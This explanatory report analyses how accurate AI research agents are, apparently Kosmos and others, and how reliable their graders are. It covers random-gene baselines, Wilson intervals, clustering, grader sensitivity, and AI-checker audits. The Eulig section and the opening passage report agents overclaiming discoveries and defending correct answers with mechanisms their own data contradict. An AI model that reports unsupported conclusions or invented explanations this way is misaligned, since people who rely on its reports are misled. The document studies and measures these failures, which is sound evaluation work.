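"Refuted" is too strong a verdict for this test. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 possible orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, which is almost the same share as the random gene sets produced. Two of the 24 orders give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would occur by chance about 8% of the time and would not meet the usual 5% threshold. The data could never have confirmed the hypothesis and don't show that it is false, but they do show that Kosmos had no good grounds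 for presenting it as a discovery.

For the second hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response to radiation varied most between the cell lines and sorted them into three groups. They then tested whether OGT predicted the response of the group that radiation suppressed most, and whether CDO1 predicted the response of the group it activated most. Only CDO1 predicted its group's response clearly better than the random genes did.

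CDO1 is the clearest success of the three tests, but its strong correlation could be a result of searching many genes. If the dataset covers about 20,000 genes, 0.39% of them is 78 genes, so a system that searched the whole dataset for strong correlations would almost certainly find one as good as CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data that Kosmos had analysed, so their test can't rule this out. They also point out that such tests can confirm associations but not causes, so Kosmos's proposal that CDO1 is an upstream regulator of the response remains untested.

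The third hypothesis was that 12 genes predict how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the 12 genes in each patient's tumour to get a risk score. The concordance index measures how often the patient with the higher score in a pair relapses first, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The 12 genes had an index of 0.613, better than all but 1.66% of 5,000 random gene sets.

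The hazard ratio was less impressive, because over a third of the random gene sets had an effect at least as large. The risk of relapse was 2.46 times as high for each extra point on the score, which is highly significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.007). Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the 12 genes partly reflect how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many other sets of genes would also reflect. A report that relied on the ordinary test would have greatly overstated how much the signature differs from random sets of genes.

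The concordance result is probably the better guide here. A hazard ratio per point depends on how widely the scores vary between patients, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not mention putting the random scores on a common scale. A random set whose scores barely vary could have a large hazard ratio and still predict relapse poorly.

### Correct answer, wrong mechanism

Comparing a hypothesis with random genes can reveal that a pattern is weak, but an agent can also explain a strong pattern incorrectly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, uses "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" for cases where an agent's result holds up when someone repeats the analysis, but the agent defends it with an explanation that its own data contradict or extends it to conditions that the data don't cover.

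Eulig gave AI agents a physics simulation in which either an electron or a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, passes a light detector buried in ice and produces flashes of light. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the light could reveal which particle had passed. One way to distinguish them is to measure the fraction of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one. When the particle passes 10 metres from the detector, this fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

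Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, and two Gemini 2.5 models attempted it four times each. In four of Claude's attempts and three of the Gemini models' eight, the answer was correct but the mechanism was wrong.

Three of the seven came from the five attempts in which Claude had complete freedom. Each time, the agent defined "early" as the first 20–25% of the event's duration instead of a fixed nanosecond. By this measure, electrons had the higher early fraction at 10 metres (0.92 against 0.69), which the agents attributed to a sharper initial burst, but the fixed measure gives the opposite result.

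The relative window misled them because electrons produced about eight times as many photons at that distance, which made rare late arrivals more likely. For example, if nine photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and a tenth arrives after 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 15 nanoseconds and contains 90% of the photons, however spread out those nine were. The measure separated the particles at 10 metres but no longer did at 25 metres, where both averaged 0.51.

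The agents noticed that their measure worked less well at longer distances and honestly limited their claims accordingly, but their explanation of why it worked at short range was false.

In another set of five attempts, Eulig planted in the background material the false statement that electrons should have the higher early fraction. All five agents checked it against their data and rejected it. One agent then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and argued that the geometry of a muon's path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. That is almost no difference, although its explanation predicted the largest difference at that distance. The agent also dismissed the early fraction as unreliable, even though muons had the higher early fraction at all three distances in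 the same table.

Whether a grader using the Kosmos rubric would catch this depends on what the summary includes. The spread of arrival times was larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres, so the agent's explanation would look like a reasonable inference if the summary gave only those two distances. If it also gave the figures for 10 metres, a careful grader could refute the explanation. The summary for the membrane fats included a figure that allowed this kind of check, the average for the control mice, and the grader used it.

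Asking agents to criticise their own conclusions had mixed results. Eulig tried a five-step process that included a section titled "What could be wrong". None of Claude's five attempts under this process ended with a correct answer and a wrong mechanism, but both of Gemini's did. However, four of Claude's attempts abandoned arrival times as their main measure, and three of those counted photons instead, so they avoided the error partly by answering an easier question.

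Eulig proposes a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict which particle will score higher under conditions that the agent did not use to justify the explanation, then looks up the answer or reruns the simulation. This check exposed four of the seven wrong mechanisms. Exposing the other three required a comparison with the fixed one-nanosecond measure, which is possible only when somebody already knows a sound measure.

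Eulig designed both checks after classifying the attempts, so catching all seven does not show how well they would work on new cases. A wrong explanation can also pass by making a correct prediction. Eulig was the only person to classify the attempts, and presents the study as evidence that this failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Testing an explanation under new conditions took Eulig at most one more simulation run, but it would be more work for biologists. For the cooled mice, it could mean another experiment.

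## The accuracy rates and their margins of error

The graders marked 81 of the 102 Kosmos statements as Supported, an overall accuracy rate of 79.4%. The rate was highest for data analysis statements and much lower for interpretation statements.

| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
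| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Mitchener and colleagues print the percentages but not the counts for each type, which follow from the percentages and the total of 102. (In their discussion of limitations, they shorten two of the rates to 85% and 57%, so a reader may come across either version.)

The groups are too small for the rates to be precise to a decimal place. Each interpretation statement accounts for 5.3 percentage points of that type's rate. If one more literature statement had passed, that type would have scored 85.7%, higher than data analysis.

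### Calculating the intervals

Another sample of statements would probably have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, and the method behind it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula, which works well for small groups and never goes above 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

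Here p is the observed accuracy rate, n is the number of statements and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For interpretation statements, p is 0.579 and n is 19, so the formula becomes (0.680 ± 0.244) / 1.202, which gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.77. Kosmos might therefore get anywhere from about 23% to 64% of its interpretations wrong.

The overall interval of 71–86% is narrower, but it still allows for a true error rate of 14% or twice that.

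### Whether the gap between types could be chance

The intervals for data analysis and interpretation overlap slightly, but the difference between the two rates could still be statistically significant.

Fisher's exact test compares the two groups. The graders refuted 16 of the 74 statements in them. If statement type made no difference, about four of those 16 would be interpretation statements, but there were eight. The chance of eight or more is 1.7%, and including equally unlikely results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.02. The gap is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 50. So Kosmos is probably worse at interpretation, but it's unclear by how much.

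This test compares the two rates that are furthest apart, and choosing that pair makes a low p-value more likely. A chi-squared test of all three rates avoids that problem and gives p ≈ 0.03. The gap between interpretation and literature is less certain (p ≈ 0.10), and the sample can't distinguish the rate for literature from the rate for data analysis.

The graders also applied different tests to different types of statements. They assumed that the results behind the interpretation statements were correct, and the gap might have been wider if they had checked those results.

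### Why 102 statements are worth fewer

The 71–86% interval is calculated as if the graded statements were independent draws from everything Kosmos might write. It is too wide for the three reports alone. If those reports contained 250 statements in all, the graders would have checked 41% of them, and the interval for the share that were correct would be about 73–85%.

But the paper's abstract applies the rate to "statements in Kosmos reports" generally. The range of 71–86% is too narrow for that purpose because statements in the same report can share errors, which statisticians call clustering.

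The refuted correlation between carnosine and membrane fats may be an example. The grader thought the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. If so, other statements based on the same values could be wrong too, and four of the six graded statements that the paper prints rely on measurements of carnosine or those fats.

Errors can also spread through reasoning because, as Gomez and colleagues point out in the quantum-device study, each interpretation builds on the ones before it. In one session, the agent reached a different verdict from the expert because it relied on a false premise about how one arrangement of carbon layers conducts electricity. A grader who sampled several claims from that session could have counted the same mistake more than once.

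The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures how much information clustering removes. Here m is the number of statements per report, and ρ is the correlation between the marks of statements in the same report. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, the statements in each report are either all right or all wrong.

With 34 statements from each report and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 33 × 0.05 = 2.65. The 102 statements then carry as much information as about 38 independent ones (102 / 2.65). The table gives the overall interval for this and other correlations.

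| Correlation within reports | Equivalent number of independent statements | 95% interval for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 71–86% |
| 0.05 | 38 | 64–89% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 60–91% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 53–93% |

The value of 0.05 and the even split of 34 per report are both assumptions. Mitchener and colleagues do not give separate results for the three reports, so nobody outside the team can estimate the correlation. It's also unclear whether the eight refuted interpretation statements were spread across the reports. If most came from one report, the apparent weakness at interpretation might be a problem with that report.

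Even a small correlation between claims may widen the margin of error a lot. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines how AI systems describe earlier work on a research question. When the researchers supplied papers to six systems, independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims (68%) that a paper was a near match for the question. The Wilson formula would give an interval of 53–81%, but the study's own interval is 38–100%, presumably because it allows for related claims.

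Another way to allow for clustering is to resample whole papers, as *Beyond fabrication* does in its study of numbers in AI-written papers. A program repeatedly draws a random set of papers, which can include the same paper more than once, and recalculates the result from all the labelled numbers in that set. The spread of 2,000 results gives the interval. This would not work well for Kosmos, because three reports can produce only ten different combinations.

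The better solution is to choose more reports. Three statements from each of 34 reports would also make 102, but with the same correlation of 0.05 they would give about as much precision as 93 independent statements, instead of 38. However, graders might have to become familiar with many more datasets, which takes time.

### How the mix of types changes the overall rate

The overall rate also depends on how many statements of each type are in the sample. Data analysis made up 54% of the Kosmos sample, literature 27% and interpretation 19%.

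A report with more interpretation would probably score lower. If half of its statements were interpretation and the rest were evenly split between the other two types, its expected accuracy rate would be 0.5 × 57.9% + 0.25 × 85.5% + 0.25 × 82.1%, or about 71%. The interval is roughly 59–83%, even without accounting for clustering, because half of the weight is on a rate based on 19 statements. Excluding interpretation would raise the graded sample's rate to 70 of 83, or 84%.

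A system can therefore become more accurate on every type of statement and still get a lower overall score. Suppose a new version of Kosmos scores 88% on data analysis, 85% on literature and 62% on interpretation, but half of its statements are interpretation and the rest are split evenly between the other two types. Its overall rate is 74%, five points below the original version's. With the original version's mix, it would have scored 82%. Anyone comparing two versions should compare the rates for each type or apply the same mix to both.

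The research question can have a similar effect. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* tested three systems on questions with different amounts of close earlier work. When the systems cited a less closely related paper, they described it as a near match 18–24% of the time. These overstatements made up a larger share of the near-match claims when few papers were close.

For example, suppose a system cites 50 loosely related papers and wrongly calls ten of them near matches. If it also correctly identifies 30 near matches, 25% of its near-match claims are wrong. If there are only five near matches to identify and it finds them all, 67% of the claims are wrong, even though the system made the same ten errors. Kosmos might likewise score lower on a dataset with few real patterns to find.

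### Comparison with other gradings

Several studies from 2026 also check AI output piece by piece, but they differ widely in what they count as a piece and as a pass.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on medical topics. A program called HallOumi checked 12,175 statements against the pages they cited and rated 5,735 of them, or 47.1%, as supported. The overviews contained about twice as many statements, 24,060, but the researchers left out headings and conversational text, statements whose cited pages the program couldn't read, and 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Counting the uncited factual statements as failures would lower the rate to 33.4%.

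HallOumi was also stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this the researchers estimate a rate of 56.7% (45.3% to 68.6%). The sample has over 12,000 statements, so sampling error alone is less than one percentage point either way. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty must come from other sources, such as the grader's unreliability, which a larger sample would do little to reduce.

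*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* grades individual criticisms from reviews of scientific papers. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On this combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

The table puts these results beside the Kosmos evaluation and other gradings. The four claims in the radiation biology row are the hypotheses that Nusrat and Nusrat tested, with the two genes in one hypothesis counted separately. The row on deep research reports comes from Huang and colleagues, and the row on AI research agents from the held-out papers in *Beyond fabrication*.

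| System | Unit | Sampling | Question asked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Statement | Random, from three reports | Does the grader's own analysis, search or reasoning support it? | 79.4% |
| Kosmos, radiation biology | Hypothesis or gene | Three hypotheses tested by outside researchers | Does it clearly beat random genes? | 1 of 4 |
| WikiCrow | Passage of one or more sentences | Sample from articles on genes, cited statements only | Does the cited source support it? | 86.1% |
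| Deep research reports | Sentence | More from important and suspicious sentences | Does the wider literature support all of it? | 73.0% |
| Google AI Overviews | Statement with a readable citation | All such statements in 3,474 overviews | Does the cited page support it, according to software? | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) |
| AI research agents | Number in a paper | More from numbers that a checker had certified | Does it come from the right result? | 76.7% (about 69% reweighted) |
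| GPT-5.2 as a reviewer | Criticism | Reviews of 82 papers | Is it correct, significant and backed by evidence? | 60.0% |
| Six AI systems describing earlier work | Claim that a paper is a near match | 38 claims about supplied papers | Is the paper really a near match? | 31.6% |

### Why the rows do not form a ranking

The table doesn't show that WikiCrow is the most reliable system, although it has the highest rate. The systems describing earlier work have one of the lowest rates, but they were graded on 38 near-match claims, a kind of statement that AI systems are prone to get wrong. A sample of everything those systems wrote might have scored much higher. In a related test, 58–90% of the wrong near-match claims, depending on the system, came with an acknowledgement that the research question was still open, so the answer could be right about the main point and wrong about a paper it cited.

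The way a sample is chosen can change the rate even when the labels stay the same. In the held-out papers from *Beyond fabrication*, people could trace 46 of 60 numbers (76.7%) to the right result. But *Beyond fabrication* deliberately oversampled numbers that its checker had certified, and those were more likely to be traceable. Weighting the numbers to match the papers as a whole lowers the rate to about 69%. The deep research sample overrepresents sentences that looked wrong, so its 73.0% is probably lower than the rate for all sentences.

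The rankings also depend on what the experts are asked to grade. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human reviewers on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those humans, who would rank higher on correctness alone, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The AI reviewers were also limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 and may have included more minor points.

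Some studies use scores that look like accuracy rates but aren't. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* compares each fact in an AI-written conclusion with an expert systematic review. Its precision score is the share of facts the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share the review contradicts. If the review supports eight of ten facts, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although 80% of the facts are supported. The fact the review doesn't mention also lowers the score, even if it is true.

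In that study, scores also fell when the researchers blocked access to the expert reviews. The combined score for precision and coverage, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped by 0.020 to 0.172. A rate can therefore depend on whether a system could look up the answer.

A fair comparison would give the same graders statements from both systems, selected and checked in the same way. It would also need many more statements than the Kosmos evaluation used. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 79.4% to 85%, an evaluator would need about 730 statements from each system, and more if statements in the same report share errors.

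### Whether there is a typical rate

The rates in the table vary too much for their average to be meaningful. AI agents can differ widely even with the same tasks and the same judge. In the benchmark that *Beyond fabrication* re-analysed, nine agents worked on the same 15 research problems, and a language model checked whether each paper matched its code. One OpenAI agent failed none of these checks, two other agents failed 16% and 28%, and the remaining six failed between 56% and 84%.

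The gradings of Kosmos, WikiCrow and deep research reports are the most useful starting point for readers of AI-written research reports, because experts checked statements on many different points. Between 14% and 27% of the statements failed. This range does not predict how an ungraded system will do, because newer systems may do better and the experts answered different questions in each study. But it is high enough to justify checking any statement that an important decision depends on.

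## How often expert graders are wrong

An accuracy rate is calculated as if graders made no mistakes. Mitchener and colleagues do not report testing their graders, but Huang and colleagues tested the experts who graded deep research reports for DeepFact. They hid statements with known answers among the ones the experts had to check, and the experts marked only 60.8% of the hidden statements correctly.

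These experts were PhD students grading reports in their own fields, so they should have been good at the task. They knew the work included hidden tests that they had to pass to get full pay. They also reported high confidence in their marks.

The test set covers 15 reports in five fields, and each expert graded three, so the result probably comes from just five people.

### Making statements with known answers

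Huang and colleagues created false statements by inserting errors into real sentences from the reports. They based these errors on a list, made in a pilot study, of the mistakes that deep research systems tend to make when they collect evidence, analyse it and generalise from it. The table paraphrases one example of each kind.

| Stage | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | One paper found that mobile DNA spreads antibiotic resistance, and another found that older resistance genes move less. | Swaps the two papers |
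| Analysing | About one in 1,000 soil bacteria carries a resistance gene. | Changes the figure to one in 300 |
| Generalising | Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in language learners. | Makes persistence the main factor and dismisses motivation and age |

This method requires little knowledge of the field, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change introduced an error. As printed, two of the three altered sentences also lost the link to their source, which could have made them harder to check or given the experts a hint.

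For the true statements, Huang and colleagues looked for sentences with a citation and a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that each cited source supported its sentence, and then a person confirmed it.

About a month after the grading, the experts saw the known-answer statements again, with an explanation of how the researchers had made them. They agreed with 99.3% of the answers, all but one if they reviewed the 143 in the test set. It's easier to agree with an answer once someone has explained it, but the check is still worth doing. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark in which AI models insert errors into scientific papers, annotators judged that 53 of 59 insertions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 by GPT-5 were real errors. If the other eight had been used as known-answer statements, their answers would have been wrong.

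### How many planted errors the experts caught

Of the 143 statements with known answers, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were true. The experts graded 87 (61%) correctly and let many false statements through. Someone who marked every statement unsupported without reading it would have got 120 (84%) right, but would also have rejected every true statement, so the experts' lower score doesn't make them useless.

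Huang and colleagues do not give separate results for true and false statements, but the totals give a range. If the experts were right about all 23 true statements, their other 64 correct marks were for planted errors, so they caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%). If they were wrong about all 23, they caught 87 (73%) and still missed 33. The real figure is probably close to 53%, because it's hard to see why experts would reject most of the true statements, which were narrow and well cited.

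These limits depend on how the researchers scored the experts' marks. Huang and colleagues merge "inconclusive" and "contradictory" when they score AI checkers, and they describe the planted errors only as unsupported, so they presumably scored the experts the same way. If they instead required the exact label, an expert who noticed a planted error but marked it "inconclusive" might have been counted as missing it, and the experts could have caught more than 73% of the errors.

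Limited time may partly explain the graders' errors. The whole project took over 400 hours of expert work, and the first round of grading accounted for 65.5% of the effort on the test set. That suggests an average of less than half an hour for each of the set's 621 statements, although a hard one can take hours. In the pilot study, the researchers noticed that annotators became less attentive as they worked through a long report.

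People miss planted errors in other kinds of work too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the planted rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off.

*Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which hundreds of reviewers for the medical journal BMJ read papers with nine major planted errors and found about three on average. In a 1998 experiment described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight errors. Peer reviewers have a harder job than graders in one respect, because an error could be anywhere in the paper, while a grader knows which sentence to check.

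Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on 100 planted errors, acknowledges this problem and notes that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

### Why the Kosmos graders may be different

The experts in DeepFact had to search the literature to check every statement. Over half of the Kosmos statements were about data analysis, and a grader can check those by running the analysis and comparing the resulting number with the report. The 28 literature statements are closer to the DeepFact task, but Kosmos's errors may be more or less obvious than those planted in DeepFact.

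Graders' accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false statements. Suppose graders mark 90% of true statements as true and 55% of false ones as false. They would get about 61% right on the DeepFact test, where most of the statements are false, but 83% right on a set in which 80% of the statements are true. A score of 60.8% on the DeepFact test therefore doesn't mean that 39% of the marks in the Kosmos evaluation were wrong.

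The Kosmos graders may have been more senior, but that wouldn't necessarily have made them more accurate. Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students partly because senior researchers, such as faculty, had often paid less attention to fine details in the pilot.

The Kosmos team could have tested its graders the same way. For data analysis, an evaluator could take a correlation that two people have independently reproduced and reverse its direction in the statement. Interpretation statements would be harder to test, because experts may not agree on which inferences are reasonable.

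### Correcting an accuracy rate for grading errors

If evaluators know how often graders make each kind of mistake, they can correct the accuracy rate. Let Se (sensitivity) be the chance that a true statement passes, and Sp (specificity) the chance that a false one fails. The statements that pass are a mixture of true ones that the graders accepted and false ones that they missed:

observed rate = true rate × Se + (1 − true rate) × (1 − Sp)

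Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se − (1 − Sp))

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders, but the same algebra works for human graders.

The table applies it to the 81 Kosmos statements that passed, with two invented sets of graders.

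| | Lenient graders | Strict graders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a true statement passes (Se) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance that a false statement fails (Sp) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| True statements that pass | 69 | 81 |
| False statements that pass | 12 | 0 |
| True statements among all 102 | 73 | 95 |
| Corrected accuracy rate | 72% | 93% |

Grading errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. A measured rate of 79.4% can result from a true rate of 72% if graders are lenient, or 93% if they are strict.

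The DeepFact result is a single overall score, which isn't enough for the formula. The next table shows five ways the experts could have got 87 of the 143 statements right, and what each would imply if the Kosmos graders made mistakes at the same rates.

| True statements marked correctly | Planted errors caught | Corrected Kosmos rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 | 61% |
| 22 of 23 | 65 of 120 | 67% |
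| 21 of 23 | 66 of 120 | 74% |
| 20 of 23 | 67 of 120 | 82% |
| 19 of 23 | 68 of 120 | 92% |

A difference of four marks on true statements changes the corrected accuracy rate by 31 percentage points. If graders mark only 18 of the 23 true statements correctly, the formula gives an impossible rate of over 100%. Most Kosmos statements are probably true, so the corrected rate depends heavily on how often graders reject true statements, and 23 true statements are too few to measure that. Evaluators who want to correct an accuracy rate should include plenty of true known-answer statements as well as planted errors, and report graders' results on each separately.

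The correction also magnifies other uncertainty in the observed rate, such as sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1. For the lenient graders above, this divisor is 0.55, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate. If Se were 0.8 and Sp were 0.4, it would become five points. When Se + Sp is exactly 1, graders pass false statements as often as true ones, so no formula can recover the true rate from the observed one.

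*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies the correction. The researchers had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of criticisms made the same point, and compared its answers with human labels for 164 pairs. It correctly classified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

### Letting an AI checker dispute the marks

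A correction can improve the overall rate, but it doesn't show which marks are wrong. Huang and colleagues tried to fix the marks themselves with a procedure they call "audit-then-score".

The experts first grade every statement on their own. An AI checker then grades the same statements, and when its verdict differs from an expert's mark, it submits that verdict with reasons and evidence. The expert compares the two cases and changes the mark only if the checker's case is stronger. In the next round, a better checker looks for further mistakes in the revised marks.

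| Round | AI checker | Known-answer statements marked correctly | Statements that needed expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

By the last round, 130 of the 143 marks were right, so the experts must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%). The three rounds of auditing together took about half as much expert time as the first round of grading.

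Evaluators could save some of that time by auditing fewer disputes. Huang and colleagues calculated that the experts would have finished at 89.5% if they had judged a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, but at only 76.2% if they had judged a quarter.

The study had no comparison group that rechecked the statements without an AI checker, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Planted errors may also suit this procedure better than real errors, which can be less clear-cut. If a sentence credits the wrong paper, a checker can find the right one and the expert can confirm it in a minute. But one report called reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, the most promising approach to scheduling projects in changing conditions. The expert marked this inconclusive because there were few direct comparisons with other methods. A checker's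 evidence is less likely to settle a question like that.

### Whether the experts were persuaded or misled

Experts might give in to a confident AI checker, so Huang and colleagues compared each expert's first mark, the checker's verdict and the expert's mark after the audit. Their percentages correspond to these counts.

| Expert's first mark | AI checker's verdict | Expert's mark after the audit | Statements |
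|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts ended up with 115 correct marks, or 80.4%, so the table must describe the first audit, with the weakest checker.

The experts and the checker disagreed about 63 statements. The checker was right about 40 of these, and the experts accepted its verdict on 32 of them. The experts were right about the other 23; they kept their mark on 19 and wrongly changed it on four. After the audit, they were right about 51 of the 63 statements (81%). They would have been right about 40 (63%) if they had always accepted the checker's verdict.

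This is good evidence that the experts weighed the arguments, at least in the first round. Huang and colleagues had also warned them that the checker made mistakes. The experts might have learned to trust the checker by the third round, but there is no similar breakdown for that round.

Less specialised graders seem easier to mislead. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI checker. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

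The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the checker's verdict and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the checker got wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from sources did better than unaided raters on the sentences it got right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse on those it got wrong. Combining the checker's verdicts with a majority vote of raters who had this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

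In a later experiment, when the pool of raters had more practice, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions where an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but produced no significant gain when the model was wrong.

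Audit-then-score shows experts the checker's verdict and reasons, the kind of help that misled the raters in the Google DeepMind study. The DeepFact experts may have been less easily misled because they knew the field and had already reached their own conclusion. An evaluator could reduce the risk further by showing the expert the evidence first, and the verdict only after the expert has reconsidered.

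### How accurate the AI checkers are

DeepFact-Eval, the checker used in the last two rounds, reads the whole report to understand a statement, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then looks in each document for the details the statement depends on, and searches again if there isn't enough evidence.

The checker agreed with the final expert marks on 83.4% of the test set when it ran on GPT-4.1, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. Marking every statement as supported would have scored about 60%. The precision and recall imply that the GPT-5 version passed 92% of the supported statements and rejected about 80% of the unsupported ones. With GPT-4.1, each statement cost $1.16 to check. Checking ten related statements together cut the cost to $0.21 each, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

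These scores probably overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because it helped revise the marks it was scored against. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the marks to a checker's style of reasoning, and they plan further expert audits to correct for this.

The checker, DeepFact-Eval, also did well on older datasets that it had not helped to mark. On ExpertQA, the researchers asked experts to re-mark 30 of the disputed statements without seeing the original mark or the checker's verdict, and the experts agreed with the checker on 28. In SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the statement that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" was marked true. But the evidence supplied with it was about common variants of the gene, and the checker correctly noted that some rare variants raise the risk.

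Both of its underlying models are more than a year old, and tests from late 2026 suggest that AI checkers have become very good at catching some kinds of error. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system that checks citations and claims in scientific papers. In three repetitions, it flagged every citation that its developers had changed to cite the wrong paper and every claim they had exaggerated beyond the evidence. It raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations and only two about the unaltered claims. The developers planted these errors themselves, so the test doesn't show how many natural errors the system would miss.

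*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) looks for naturally occurring errors among claims that an AI checker had accepted. Experts reviewed 100 of these claims without seeing the checker's reasoning and found five that were wrong, all small deviations from the guidelines. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Checking claims against guidelines is a narrower task than grading a research report, because the guidelines contain the answer.

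Of the accepted claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of a random selection. The percentages imply only three errors among 11 disputed claims, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the gap supports the idea behind audit-then-score, that experts should spend their time on disputed statements.

When an AI judge and an expert disagree, the expert is sometimes wrong. For *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written news, fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim that experts had called true was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

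### Why agreement doesn't prove that a mark is correct

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, though evaluators often have two people grade the same statements and treat high agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the first DeepFact audit, the expert and the AI checker initially agreed on 80 statements with known answers, and both were wrong on 16 of them (20%).

The experts and the checker can be wrong about the same statement even if they don't share any particular blind spot. The experts were wrong about 39% of the statements and the checker about 27%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 11% of the statements (0.39 × 0.27), which is almost exactly what happened. Audit-then-score can't correct these errors until a later checker disagrees, because until then the expert has no dispute to judge.

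Graders who share habits are more likely to miss the same false statements. Suppose two graders each miss 40% of false statements. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same 16%. If they search the same database with the same keywords, they may overlook the same papers, and this overlap could rise to as much as 40%, even though the graders would agree more often.

High agreement can also come from giving most statements the same mark. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists assessed 908 criticisms of papers and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But two people who each mark 89% of criticisms correct at random will agree 0.89² + 0.11², or 80%, of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.28. AC1, a measure less sensitive to lopsided marks, was 0.82 for the same data, so the same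 graders can look mediocre or excellent depending on the measure.

The Kosmos marks were lopsided too. Two graders who each marked 79.4% of statements Supported at random would agree on 67% of them.

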